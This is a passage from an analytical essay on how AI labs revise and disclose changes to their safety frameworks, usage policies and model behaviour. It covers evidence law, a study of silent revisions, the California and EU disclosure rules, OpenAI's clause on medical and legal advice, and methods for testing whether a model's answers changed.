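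The court also doubted that a mass producer needed the protection. It reasoned that a company selling thousands of vehicles would be foolish to leave a defect unfixed, and face many more lawsuits, just to keep a jury from hearing about the improvement. That reasoning seems even stronger for a lab whose model millions of people use. The drafters of the federal rule took the opposite view, and a 1997 amendment made clear that Rule 407 applies to product defects.

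The difference could affect current lawsuits. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California state court, partly under strict liability. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, *Ault* may let them tell a jury about safety changes that OpenAI made after their son's death. In federal court, Rule 407 would usually bar them from using the same changes to prove a defect. The venue may therefore matter to OpenAI's lawyers, but a lab that serves the whole country can't know in advance where the next plaintiff will sue.

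A lab can also benefit from publicising a change. Several states want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, and if OpenAI has already made those changes, it could argue that an order is unnecessary. This gives OpenAI a legal reason to announce safety measures prominently, even though it also has legal reasons not to explain them in detail.

Rule 407 gives more protection to the fix than to the explanation for it. Several federal courts have held that a company's investigation of an accident is not itself a safety measure, so a plaintiff may be able to use the findings even when the resulting change is inadmissible. A lab that follows its lawyers' advice might therefore change the rule promptly and publish something like the short notice. A thin explanation is not strong evidence that the lab has no safety rationale, but readers have no reason to assume a good one either.

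Congress has dealt with a similar problem in aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes reports on the causes of plane crashes, and federal law bars anyone from using them as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A similar rule for labs' explanations would give labs one less reason to stay silent. But it would also deprive injured users of useful evidence, and a lab, unlike the safety board, would be investigating itself.

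## Do labs' own accounts show readers what changed?

Nobody can judge the reasons for a change they haven't noticed. A lab that revises a long document may explain its main change well and leave out twenty others. A reader would have to compare the old and new versions line by line to catch them all. Few people have time for that, so most rely on the lab's own account, such as a changelog or a blog post.

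The best evidence on what labs' own accounts leave out concerns safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these documents and counted as silent any material change that the company's own account does not identify. On a strict count, almost two-thirds of the changes were silent.

### How to count a silent revision

Twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks. Zhu collected every public version and whatever each company had published about its changes. Seven of the companies had issued more than one labelled version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 of their revisions.

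A commitment here is any statement in which the company commits itself to a practice, whether it uses "must" or only "may". Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version, recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it, and noted new commitments. A change was material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Zhu did not count new wording with the same force as a material change.

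Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the company's account alone. Suppose a lab used to test its models every three months and now tests them every six. If it writes "we now test every six months instead of every three", it has announced the change. If it writes "we have adjusted our testing schedule", it has only partly announced the change, because readers can't tell whether testing has become more or less frequent. If it doesn't mention testing, the change is silent.

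The partly announced changes could reasonably go either way, so Zhu calculated two rates:

- Strict rate = (partly announced changes + unannounced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = unannounced changes ÷ all material changes

For example, a lab might make 10 material changes, fully announce 4, partly announce 3 and not mention 3. The strict rate is (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 0.6, and the lenient rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. The difference is the share of changes that the lab partly announced.

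### What the companies left out

The real figures were close to those in the example. Eight of the 12 revisions came with some kind of account. They contained 392 material changes. Under the strict reading, 64% of these changes were silent, compared with 30% under the lenient one.

| Revision | Material changes | Items in the company's account | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 11 | 56% | 15% |
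| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 3 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 12 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 3 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 7 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 6 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 3 | 71% | 25% |

xAI, the maker of Grok, made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. In one, it removed a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a test and put a general statement about acceptable risk in its place.

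Some companies announced unflattering changes. Meta recorded in its changelog that it had changed its measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI, however, left a change on outside access out of its 12-item changelog. The first version of its framework included a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access to its models, but the second kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation.

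One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had described AI that substantially accelerated AI progress ("e.g. 2x") compared with 2020–2024 rates. The company replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates", which is harder to test, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu counted this as partly announced, since readers would at least know that the definitions had changed.

Longer accounts did not help much. Companies that listed more items tended to have lower strict rates, but with eight revisions this could easily be chance, and the pattern almost disappears after adjusting for the number of changes each company had to describe. Both rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient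 rate to 20%.

### Which changes stayed silent

Across all 12 revisions, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 commitments that the companies added. If those are included, a little under half of all material changes were weakenings. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others, but excluding these mixed cases only lowers the 75% to 70%. None of these figures is weighted by importance, so losing a promise to pause training counts the same as losing a promise to hold a meeting.

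Companies were less likely to announce weakenings than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The difference was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account, but some of these contained very few strengthenings (OpenAI's had two).

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is "structural secrecy", a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used in her account of the *Challenger* launch decision. It means that specialisation stops people in any one part of an organisation from seeing how all its departures from the rules add up. In a lab, the people who write the changelog would describe the changes they had intended, theme by theme, and miss many of the individual edits. This fits the large number of partly announced changes, but it doesn't explain why bad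 news should be left out more often than good news.

Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling implies that an organisation will display whatever earns it trust, so one would expect a company to advertise the commitments it adds and say less about those it loosens. Zhu therefore thinks decoupling explains the gap better, but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, because the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they worked on.

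The case for decoupling is also weaker than the main figures suggest. On the lenient reading, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, so the gap nearly vanishes. Companies mentioned the subject of the change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but they were less likely to make clear that a rule had been weakened. Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework. It changed this to at least every twelve months and described the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". That wording could come from a company that wanted to hide a weakening or from one whose staff write all their changelogs in the same bland style.

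Microsoft's wording also shows that a legal rule can lead a company to promise less. Once a law sets a minimum, a company that has been doing more may lower its own standard to match. By Microsoft's own account, this change was at least partly about the law.

### How reliable the count is

No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. A Claude model made the first pass with Zhu, who then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. The same model repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined every row where any repeat disagreed. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty. Agreement between models shows that the instructions are clear enough to follow consistently, but it doesn't show that a careful human reader would agree. All the models also came from Anthropic, one of the companies studied.

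The coders agreed much more on whether a change was material than on whether a company had announced it. Zhu measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The two extra models' codes scored about 0.6 against Zhu's on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The strict rate did not depend heavily on the coder. In the sample, it was 52% and 55% with the two models' codes and 58% with Zhu's.

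The lenient rate is less reliable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, mainly because many changes moved from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The evidence that companies fail to announce most changes clearly is therefore stronger than the evidence for any precise figure for how many they never mention.

Zhu also did not measure how well banks or airlines describe changes to their own safety rules, so readers cannot tell from the study whether 64% is unusually high. Most importantly for chatbot users, the study covers safety frameworks, not behaviour policies. A lab might describe changes to its rules on suicide or drug doses more carefully because the public cares about them, or less carefully because no law requires it to justify them.

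### How Anthropic explained its largest revision

A company can fully explain why it changed a policy without listing what it changed. The clearest example is version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, which implied that it would pause if it could not.

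In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that this approach no longer made sense because catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do. It said that if one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it would promote but "cannot commit to following [...] unilaterally". It also promised two new kinds of document: regular Risk Reports on its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

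Anthropic's account does well by the standard the Supreme Court set in *Fox*, because the company openly said that it was changing its position and gave a reason that one can argue with. Williams and Freund argued with that reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research organisation. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, and thought that by its own logic the company should push harder for regulation. But they noted that the old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors did not adopt similar ones, and they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep.

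Yet of the 86 material changes that Zhu found in this revision, Anthropic announced 28, partly announced 31 and never identified 27. On the strict reading, which counts partly announced changes as silent, 58 were silent. Anthropic's account ran to more than 14,000 words by Zhu's count, but it omitted, among other changes, the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also dropped its commitments on security audits from the policy. Weaker versions of them survive in a separate compliance document, but the account never connects the two.

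Zhu's coding was fairly generous to Anthropic in places. For example, the company dropped a promise to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in certain security emergencies. Anthropic did not mention this promise specifically, but Zhu counted the change as announced because the company had said it was giving up hard unilateral commitments as a class.

Williams and Freund made their own list of the main changes. One was that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from its risk categories, along with references to cyber operations. The new policy did not explain why. Williams and Freund guessed that Anthropic no longer thought these risks likely to be catastrophic. They may be right, but Anthropic should have explained a change that involves nuclear weapons.

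Anthropic promises in its policy to "record the differences from the prior draft in the Change Log". The entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, one calling the update a comprehensive rewrite and the other linking to a post that summarises the changes. The entry for version 2.0, by contrast, covers about ten changes and usually gives a reason for each. For example, Anthropic said it moved from testing every three months to every six partly because the shorter interval forced teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones.

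Anthropic's employees sometimes fill gaps in the company's account. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a personal post on the day of the release, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), in which he wrote that he expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". Zhu left posts like this out of the count because they are not the company's own account. This seems right, since a company can disown an employee's explanation if it becomes inconvenient.

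### Redlines

A redline is a copy of a document that marks every addition and deletion. Anthropic is the only developer in Zhu's study that publishes them. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) offers redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which changed the most. The omission may be innocent, because a redline of a complete rewrite would consist mostly of deleted pages followed by new ones. A table showing what happened to each old commitment would have been more useful.

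Version 3.1, which followed in April 2026, shows how much a redline can add. Anthropic described two clarifications, which it said did not significantly change the policy, and smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. The redline marked all five, but someone who read only the two written accounts would have missed two of them on the strict reading. One of those two concerned how Anthropic uses its employees' feedback on Risk Reports. Anthropic might reasonably reply that this change is minor, but the redline lets readers judge that for themselves.

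A redline gives every edit the same prominence, whether it corrects a comma or deletes a promise, so readers still have to work out which edits matter and whether they make the policy stronger or weaker.

### Adaptation or weakening?

Labs have good reasons to revise their frameworks as models gain new abilities and researchers learn which tests work. A shorter list of tests may mean that the lab has dropped a useless one or stopped looking for a danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without change logs and justifications.

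One study scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The study found that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its promises. If a commitment is that vague, readers may learn little about a change to it, even from a redline that marks every edit.

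Stelling and colleagues ask for both a list of changes and the reasons for them, and the Anthropic case suggests why readers need both. The company's argument about competition may justify dropping the promise to pause, but it doesn't obviously justify dropping nuclear risks from its policy. Only readers who know about both changes can see that the argument supports one better than the other. Elaine Duke's memo ending DACA had the same problem, because it gave a reason for only part of what she had done.

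### What California and the EU require

California's governor signed the state's law on safety frameworks, *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), in September 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), its framework duties apply to companies that develop the most computationally demanding models and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must comply with their published frameworks and review them at least once a year. If they materially modify a framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

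Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must also give the EU's AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed.

Neither California's law nor the European rule requires a company to identify every change. A company that rewrites 86 commitments could comply with California's law by publishing the new text with an essay about competition. The European rule goes a little further because it calls for an account of how the framework changed, but Zhu thinks a line such as "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive" would satisfy it. So far, nothing indicates that California's law has made companies' accounts more complete. The strict rate was 60% for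 the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after, but that is too few revisions to show the law's effect.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A company would already have most of this information, so compiling the list should take little work compared with writing the framework. The list would also help outside auditors, because an auditor who reads only the current version will treat any promise weakened without notice as if it had always been that weak.

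Companies would probably resist labelling a change as a weakening of their policy, because a plaintiff could quote the label in court. They would also decide, at least at first, which changes were material, a term SB 53 doesn't define. Even so, critics could challenge a false or incomplete list more easily than a vague essay, because they could point to the false or missing entry.

SB 53 may also encourage companies to weaken their frameworks in some of the ways that a list would expose. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. The company can avoid that risk by removing a promise before breaking it, if it publishes a justification.

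Anthropic now keeps its commitments under such laws in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. There it promises to publish a changelog as well as a justification, which is more than California requires. But in one entry, from March 2026, Anthropic wrote only that it had revised its risk tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models", without saying whether they became stricter. Zhu found that Anthropic had also withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so readers could not check the company's account of what it had changed.

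### Changelogs for behaviour policies

These rules don't cover behaviour policies, so a lab that changes its model's rule on drug doses can choose what to tell people. OpenAI tells them a fair amount. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026 and briefly list the main changes in each.

Some of the descriptions would pass Zhu's strict test. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that it had renamed the highest level of authority in the Spec from "Platform" to "Root" and placed it above "System", which had previously been its equal. A reader would know exactly what had changed and in which direction. But in August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had added "additional clarity" to its principles on how the model should relate to teenagers. If that update changed what the model may say to a teenager, readers could not tell from the notes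 whether the rules had become stricter or more permissive.

Each of the four notes also includes a general line about other edits, such as "a few other small changes and copy edits". This will usually be accurate, but if OpenAI narrowed its guidance on doses and considered the change small, a parent who read the notes would not learn about it.

Even an incomplete changelog is useful, because it gives a date and shows readers where to start looking. Critics can also test its claims. If a lab calls its edits minor and someone finds a reversed safety rule among them, that is much stronger evidence against the lab than the same reversal would be without a changelog. The risk of publishing one is therefore small for a careful lab and larger for a careless one.

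Readers of the Model Spec can compare versions themselves instead of relying on the notes. When OpenAI announced the February 2025 version, it said that it would publish new versions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and would no longer write a blog post for every update. OpenAI describes the GitHub collection as an archive of every version released since 12 February 2025, along with the source text. Free software can mark the differences between any two of these versions in seconds. The archive doesn't include the original 2024 version, so readers would need to find a copy of that elsewhere.

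Because the versions are public, outsiders could also calculate a silent revision rate for the Model Spec. They would need to decide what counts as a material change, which may be harder for a rule about conversation than for a promise about testing. For instance, an added example might require the model to give a dose it would previously have withheld, even though the rule stays the same.

A complete record of the Spec would still leave out changes to the product. In a February 2026 entry, OpenAI explained that when it shortened its model's default thinking time on 10 January, it also unintentionally lowered a setting for people who wanted longer reasoning. It restored the setting more than three weeks later. No published rule had changed, but users who noticed worse answers in the meantime might have wrongly suspected a secret policy.

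### Old versions and outside trackers

Changes to usage policies and similar terms are often harder to follow. In *The Governance of Intimacy*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the terms of service and privacy policies of six romantic chatbot platforms, three Western and three Chinese. Only Grok kept earlier versions of its terms publicly available. Two of the Chinese platforms promised to notify users of major changes, usually through a message in the app. But Grok's terms treat a new effective date at the top of the page as sufficient notice for users worldwide, so someone who uses Grok every day could agree to new terms without hearing about them.

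xAI, which makes Grok, keeps a good archive of its terms but published no account of its four safety framework revisions. Readers therefore can't tell much about how a lab handles its safety commitments from how well it archives its terms.

Companies also replace files without changing the version number. Zhu found nine cases, most of them trivial corrections. But by late March 2025, Meta had narrowed the scope of its framework while keeping the label "version 1.1". The old text covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, and the new text covered only those that exceed them, so two people citing version 1.1 could have been referring to different rules.

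Outsiders can guard against this by keeping their own copies. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine automatically saves web pages, and Zhu relied on it for 14 files, including both copies of Meta's version 1.1. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used it in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* to recover most of the history of AI companies' privacy policies. They collected 74 versions and identified 3,463 edits to individual sentences. In one small but telling edit, Mistral, a French lab, went from claiming to use "best practices" to filter personal data to claiming only "good practices". The study excluded usage policies, but the same method should work for them.

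The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a continuous version of this exercise called the AI Policy Watchtower. Zhu describes it as a log of edits to AI companies' policy documents, including edits they did not announce. It doesn't measure how much of each revision went unannounced or whether edits that weaken a policy are more likely to go unannounced. But it can alert people to an edit soon after it happens, while journalists can still ask the company about it and users can still test the old model.

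Saved copies can also leave the date of a change uncertain. Suppose an archive has a copy of a lab's usage policy from 1 May that allows customers to rely on the chatbot for medication doses, and another from 20 May that forbids it. If a family sued on 10 May, nobody can tell from the copies whether the lab changed the policy before or after the lawsuit. A tracker that checked the page every day or a dated changelog from the lab would settle the order.

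## Does the model change when the policy does? The rules on medical and legal advice

Even a complete record of a policy's wording doesn't show whether the model's behavior has changed. In late 2025, many people read a new version of OpenAI's usage policy and concluded that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. OpenAI denied this, and ChatGPT continued to draft contracts when asked.

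### A clause that readers mistook for a ban

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October, prohibited customers from using the company's services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional had "appropriate involvement". It gave law and medicine as examples. On 1 November the news outlet Nexta posted on X that ChatGPT had stopped giving specific guidance on treatment, legal issues and money because of regulation and fear of lawsuits. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT From Giving Medical, Legal or Financial Advice* repeated the claim.

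Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, replied that it was "Not true". Kanchwala (2025), in *'No Change In Our Terms', ChatGPT Exec Denies Reports Of Restrictions*, quotes Singhal as saying that this was not a new change to the terms and that "Model behaviour remains unchanged".

Singhal was nearly right about the terms. Techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor* quotes the previous ChatGPT policy, which already barred "providing tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice" unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the user disclosed the AI's role and limitations. OpenAI had split its rules into separate lists in January 2024 (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). In October 2025 it merged its universal policy, its ChatGPT policy and its policy for developers using the API into one. The changelog describes the result as "a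 universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services".

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* cited that changelog as evidence that OpenAI had not changed its rules on sensitive topics. But changelogs often leave things out, and the wording did change. OpenAI replaced "review" by a professional with "appropriate involvement", which is vaguer. It also dropped the duty to disclose the use of AI and no longer named financial advice, though some of that advice requires a licence anyway. The supposed new ban therefore required slightly less of customers than the old rule.

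The text wasn't new by November either. OpenAI had put it on its website by 3 October, almost four weeks before it took effect.

Law firms disagreed about what the clause meant. KJK's *ChatGPT Restrictions Explained* (December 2025) said that OpenAI had tightened its rules on requests for professional advice. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* said that the tools would keep working as before and that users could still ask for medical or legal advice. Baker Donelson was right to distinguish the policy from the tools' behavior, because the clause is part of a usage policy, which binds the customer and doesn't instruct the model.

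### Who is the clause for?

Baker Donelson concluded that the revisions "essentially attempt to limit liability" for the model's output. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports similar views from several lawyers. Brenda Leong, of the law firm ZwillGen, thought OpenAI wanted to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, said the clause would make it harder to sue OpenAI for malpractice, because such a claim needs something like an agreement to give advice. Oliver Roberts, of Holtzman Vogel, suggested OpenAI might even countersue a user for breaking its terms, but doubted that anyone yet knew whether the wording would hold up in court.

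On the lawyers' reading, the clause would help OpenAI defend itself if a parent sued over a wrong dose, but it would not make a wrong dose less likely. If OpenAI had thought its answers about doses were too dangerous, the obvious remedy would have been to change the model, which it said it had not done. The clause alone is therefore weak evidence of a safety measure.

More charitably, OpenAI may have had businesses in mind, such as a start-up that sells an "AI doctor" with no doctor involved. The old rule was one example in a ban on activities that could harm "others", which fits a start-up better than a patient asking about their own pills. Bai notes that in 2024 OpenAI also banned custom chatbots meant for "performing regulated activities". State laws restrict businesses in similar ways. Baker Donelson cites Illinois, which bars companies from providing therapy through AI unless a licensed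 professional delivers it. Merging the policies would also help a clinic that previously had to work out which of three documents applied to it.

If this reading is correct, the clause could protect the start-up's customers, provided that OpenAI enforces it. The evidence of enforcement would be warnings sent to businesses and accounts closed, which questioning ChatGPT would not reveal.

OpenAI's next revision of its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, supports the charitable reading because it applies the clause only to people who build or offer AI tools for others.

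| In force | What customers may not do | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Before 29 October 2025 (ChatGPT policy) | Provide tailored legal, medical or financial advice | A qualified professional reviews it, and the customer discloses the AI's role and limitations |
| From 29 October 2025 | Provide tailored advice that requires a licence | A licensed professional is appropriately involved |
| From 20 November 2026 | Build or offer AI tools that give others such advice | A licensed professional is appropriately involved |

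Someone who asks about their own prescription now clearly complies with the policy. The new version also forbids customers from implying that the AI holds professional credentials. A California law in force since January 2026 already prohibits developers and deployers from implying that an AI holds medical credentials, so OpenAI may have added the sentence partly to match the law.

OpenAI didn't tell readers that it had rewritten the clause. Its changelog and its summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), mention clearer "requirements for high-stakes uses", but those requirements are in a different part of the policy and concern automated actions without human review. On Zhu's strict count, this would probably be a silent revision. Carelessness seems a better explanation than concealment, since most users would welcome the change.

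The rewrite also counts somewhat against the liability reading, because a company that wanted grounds to countersue ordinary users would have had little reason to give those grounds up. But OpenAI has other protection: according to *Shadow AI in Consumer Health*, ChatGPT's users agree to use its output at their own risk and not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. The same paper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have released products called ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare, so whatever the clause was for, OpenAI was not withdrawing from health questions.

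Older cases about practising law without a licence give only limited guidance on chatbots. According to Bloomberg Government, a court convicted a non-lawyer in 1967 over a bestselling book about estate planning, but the conviction was overturned after a First Amendment challenge. In 2014 South Carolina's Supreme Court held that LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, was not practising law, because it helped customers complete forms with their own information. That defence applies less well to ChatGPT, which writes its own answer for each person.

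Each state would have to decide whether to bring such a claim against OpenAI or its users. A usage policy would probably not help much against a state, because the state never agreed to it. The states that sued in 2026 complained about dangerous medical advice, but mainly alongside the allegation that OpenAI had described ChatGPT as safe. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* points out that chatbots aren't covered by any equivalent of malpractice law, and proposes that legislators extend doctors' liability to chatbots that offer medical guidance.

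### How an outsider can test a model

Anyone could have refuted the claim of a total ban in November 2025 by asking ChatGPT a medical question, which it still answered. Finding out whether a model has become slightly more cautious, or more cautious about only some subjects, takes a more careful test.

Suppose a lab announces that its model will stop calculating medicine doses for children. A tester needs a fixed set of questions, and some should concern adults, because more refusals there would mean the change went further than the lab announced. The tester also needs the model's answers from before the lab published the rule and from after the change. A tester who first questioned ChatGPT on 28 October 2025 would have missed any change OpenAI had made since posting its new policy at the start of the month.

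Models often answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to ask it repeatedly. If a model refuses a question half the time, one answer from before the policy change and one from after will disagree half the time even if nothing has changed. Ten or twenty answers to each question give a much better estimate of the refusal rate. Spreading them over several days also helps. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) found that refusals to recommend remedies clustered by date and by chatbot, which suggested that they had more to do with changes to the chatbots than with the patients' complaints.

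Whoever scores the answers should not know which ones came after the change, because people who expect more refusals may count borderline answers as refusals. The tester can remove dates and model names, shuffle the answers, and write down beforehand what counts as a refusal.

A comparison model shows what would probably have happened anyway. The calculation is:

Estimated effect = (change in the lab's model) − (change in the comparison model)

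If refusals rise from 10% to 40% in the lab's model and from 10% to 15% in a rival's, the estimated effect is 30 − 5, or 25 percentage points. If the rival changed its own rules for the same reason, the calculation will understate the effect. This is a problem for the October 2025 policy, because Baker Donelson says Anthropic had made a similar revision in August.

Avancini and Longui (2026) carried out most of these steps in *Evaluation of ChatGPT’s reliability in answering questions about short stature*. They asked ChatGPT 36 questions about short children, each in three phrasings, at the start, after three months and after a year. By the last round GPT-4o had replaced GPT-4. Three specialists scored the answers without knowing the date or the model.

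ChatGPT recommended seeing a health professional in 80.6% of answers in the first round, 85.2% in the second and 34.3% in the third. The first two rounds used the same model, so the gap of about five points between them gives a rough idea of ordinary variation. The later fall of 51 points is far too large to attribute to it. A third of the answers scored better than in the first round and fewer than a fifth scored worse, though the overall improvement was not statistically significant. Avancini and Longui had no comparison model and did not link the fall to any policy. They suggest that OpenAI may have trained the model to satisfy users or deliberately changed how it responds, but they can't tell which from their test.

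### Checking for other updates

A lab may update its model around the time it changes a policy, so a tester can easily attribute a change in the model's answers to the wrong cause. In October 2025, OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec two days before the usage policy took effect. A shift in ChatGPT's answers that week could have come from training the model to follow the new Spec, from a filter, or from an unrelated update.

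Developers can sometimes request a dated version of a model, which is supposed to stay the same, but most models don't have one. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models and could request a dated version of only five. They requested the rest by name or version label, and AI companies can update the models behind some of those names and labels without notice.

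Outsiders can look for such updates by tracking the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which some companies provide along with its answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes this method and reports 37 suspected changes from hourly checks of 189 access points from ten companies over more than four months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. Two of the companies replied that they could not share details.

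Many companies don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output. It finds prompts on which the model is close to switching between answers, so that a tiny change to the model noticeably alters how often each answer appears. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best one that uses only text. Either method can show when a model changed, but not what the change was for, so the tester still needs the questions about doses.

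Tests through the API also miss any filter that a lab adds only to its app, so a tester who wants to know what ordinary users see should ask at least some of the questions in the app.

### How often models add a disclaimer

Researchers have measured whether models warn people about medical advice, but they disagree about what counts as a warning. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model and 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. Even the 2022 model included one in only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety.

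Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, so "see your doctor" did not count. The starting figure also comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and disclaimer rates varied widely between companies. In 2024, one of Google's models still included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. The fall looks real, but its exact size depends on which models were in the sample.

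A broader definition gives almost the opposite result. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. They put disclaimers and referrals on one scale and found that 97% of the answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. The patients described undiagnosed symptoms and had not yet seen anyone in person, so a referral was usually sensible. This may be why GPT-4o nearly always gave one here, but in only about a third of its answers to Avancini and Longui's more general questions.

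Flathers and colleagues avoided this confusion in their November 2026 study by recording disclaimers separately from advice to see a professional. They wrote 19 mental health cases from the point of view of a clinician, a relative and a patient, and collected 35,055 answers. Many models answered clinicians in the style of a professional consultation, but gave relatives and patients simpler, more hedged advice. A tester therefore has to keep the supposed speaker the same before and after a policy change.

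Disclaimer rates also depend on the kind of question. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found that GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays of patients with cerebral palsy. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers when they showed mammograms to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Treating those two figures as "before" and "after" would lead to a badly wrong conclusion.

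For the same reason, these studies can't show whether the October 2025 policy changed anything. Sharma and Reis collected their answers before it, and Flathers and colleagues published their study a year after it, using different questions and mostly different models. Sharma and colleagues found that explicit disclaimers had become rare in answers to common medical questions months before OpenAI revised the policy. Companies were therefore removing warnings from answers, or letting them disappear, while keeping them in their terms. That would suit a company that wanted legal protection without annoying its customers. Disclaimers may also have become rarer because models improved. For medical images, Sharma and colleagues found that the more accurate models included fewer disclaimers.

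It isn't obvious that users lost much protection. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people read 15 invented chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. This is only modest evidence, because the conversations also differed in accuracy and tone, and people may not do what they say they would. Still, it is a reason not to measure safety by counting disclaimers.

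A missing referral can matter more than a missing disclaimer. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 400 real health conversations, 100 from each of four countries in the Global South, and rated 128 as high-risk. In 56 of those 128, ChatGPT failed to make a needed referral to a professional or to urgent care, and 61 contained incorrect or harmful advice. Studies like this come closer to measuring harm than searching for the words "I am not a doctor" does.

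### OpenAI's own test of its models

OpenAI has published a test of whether its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific points in the Spec. Each conversation comes with a note on what would count as compliance. In one example, a developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and a user asks for three. The model follows the Spec only if it writes a single haiku.

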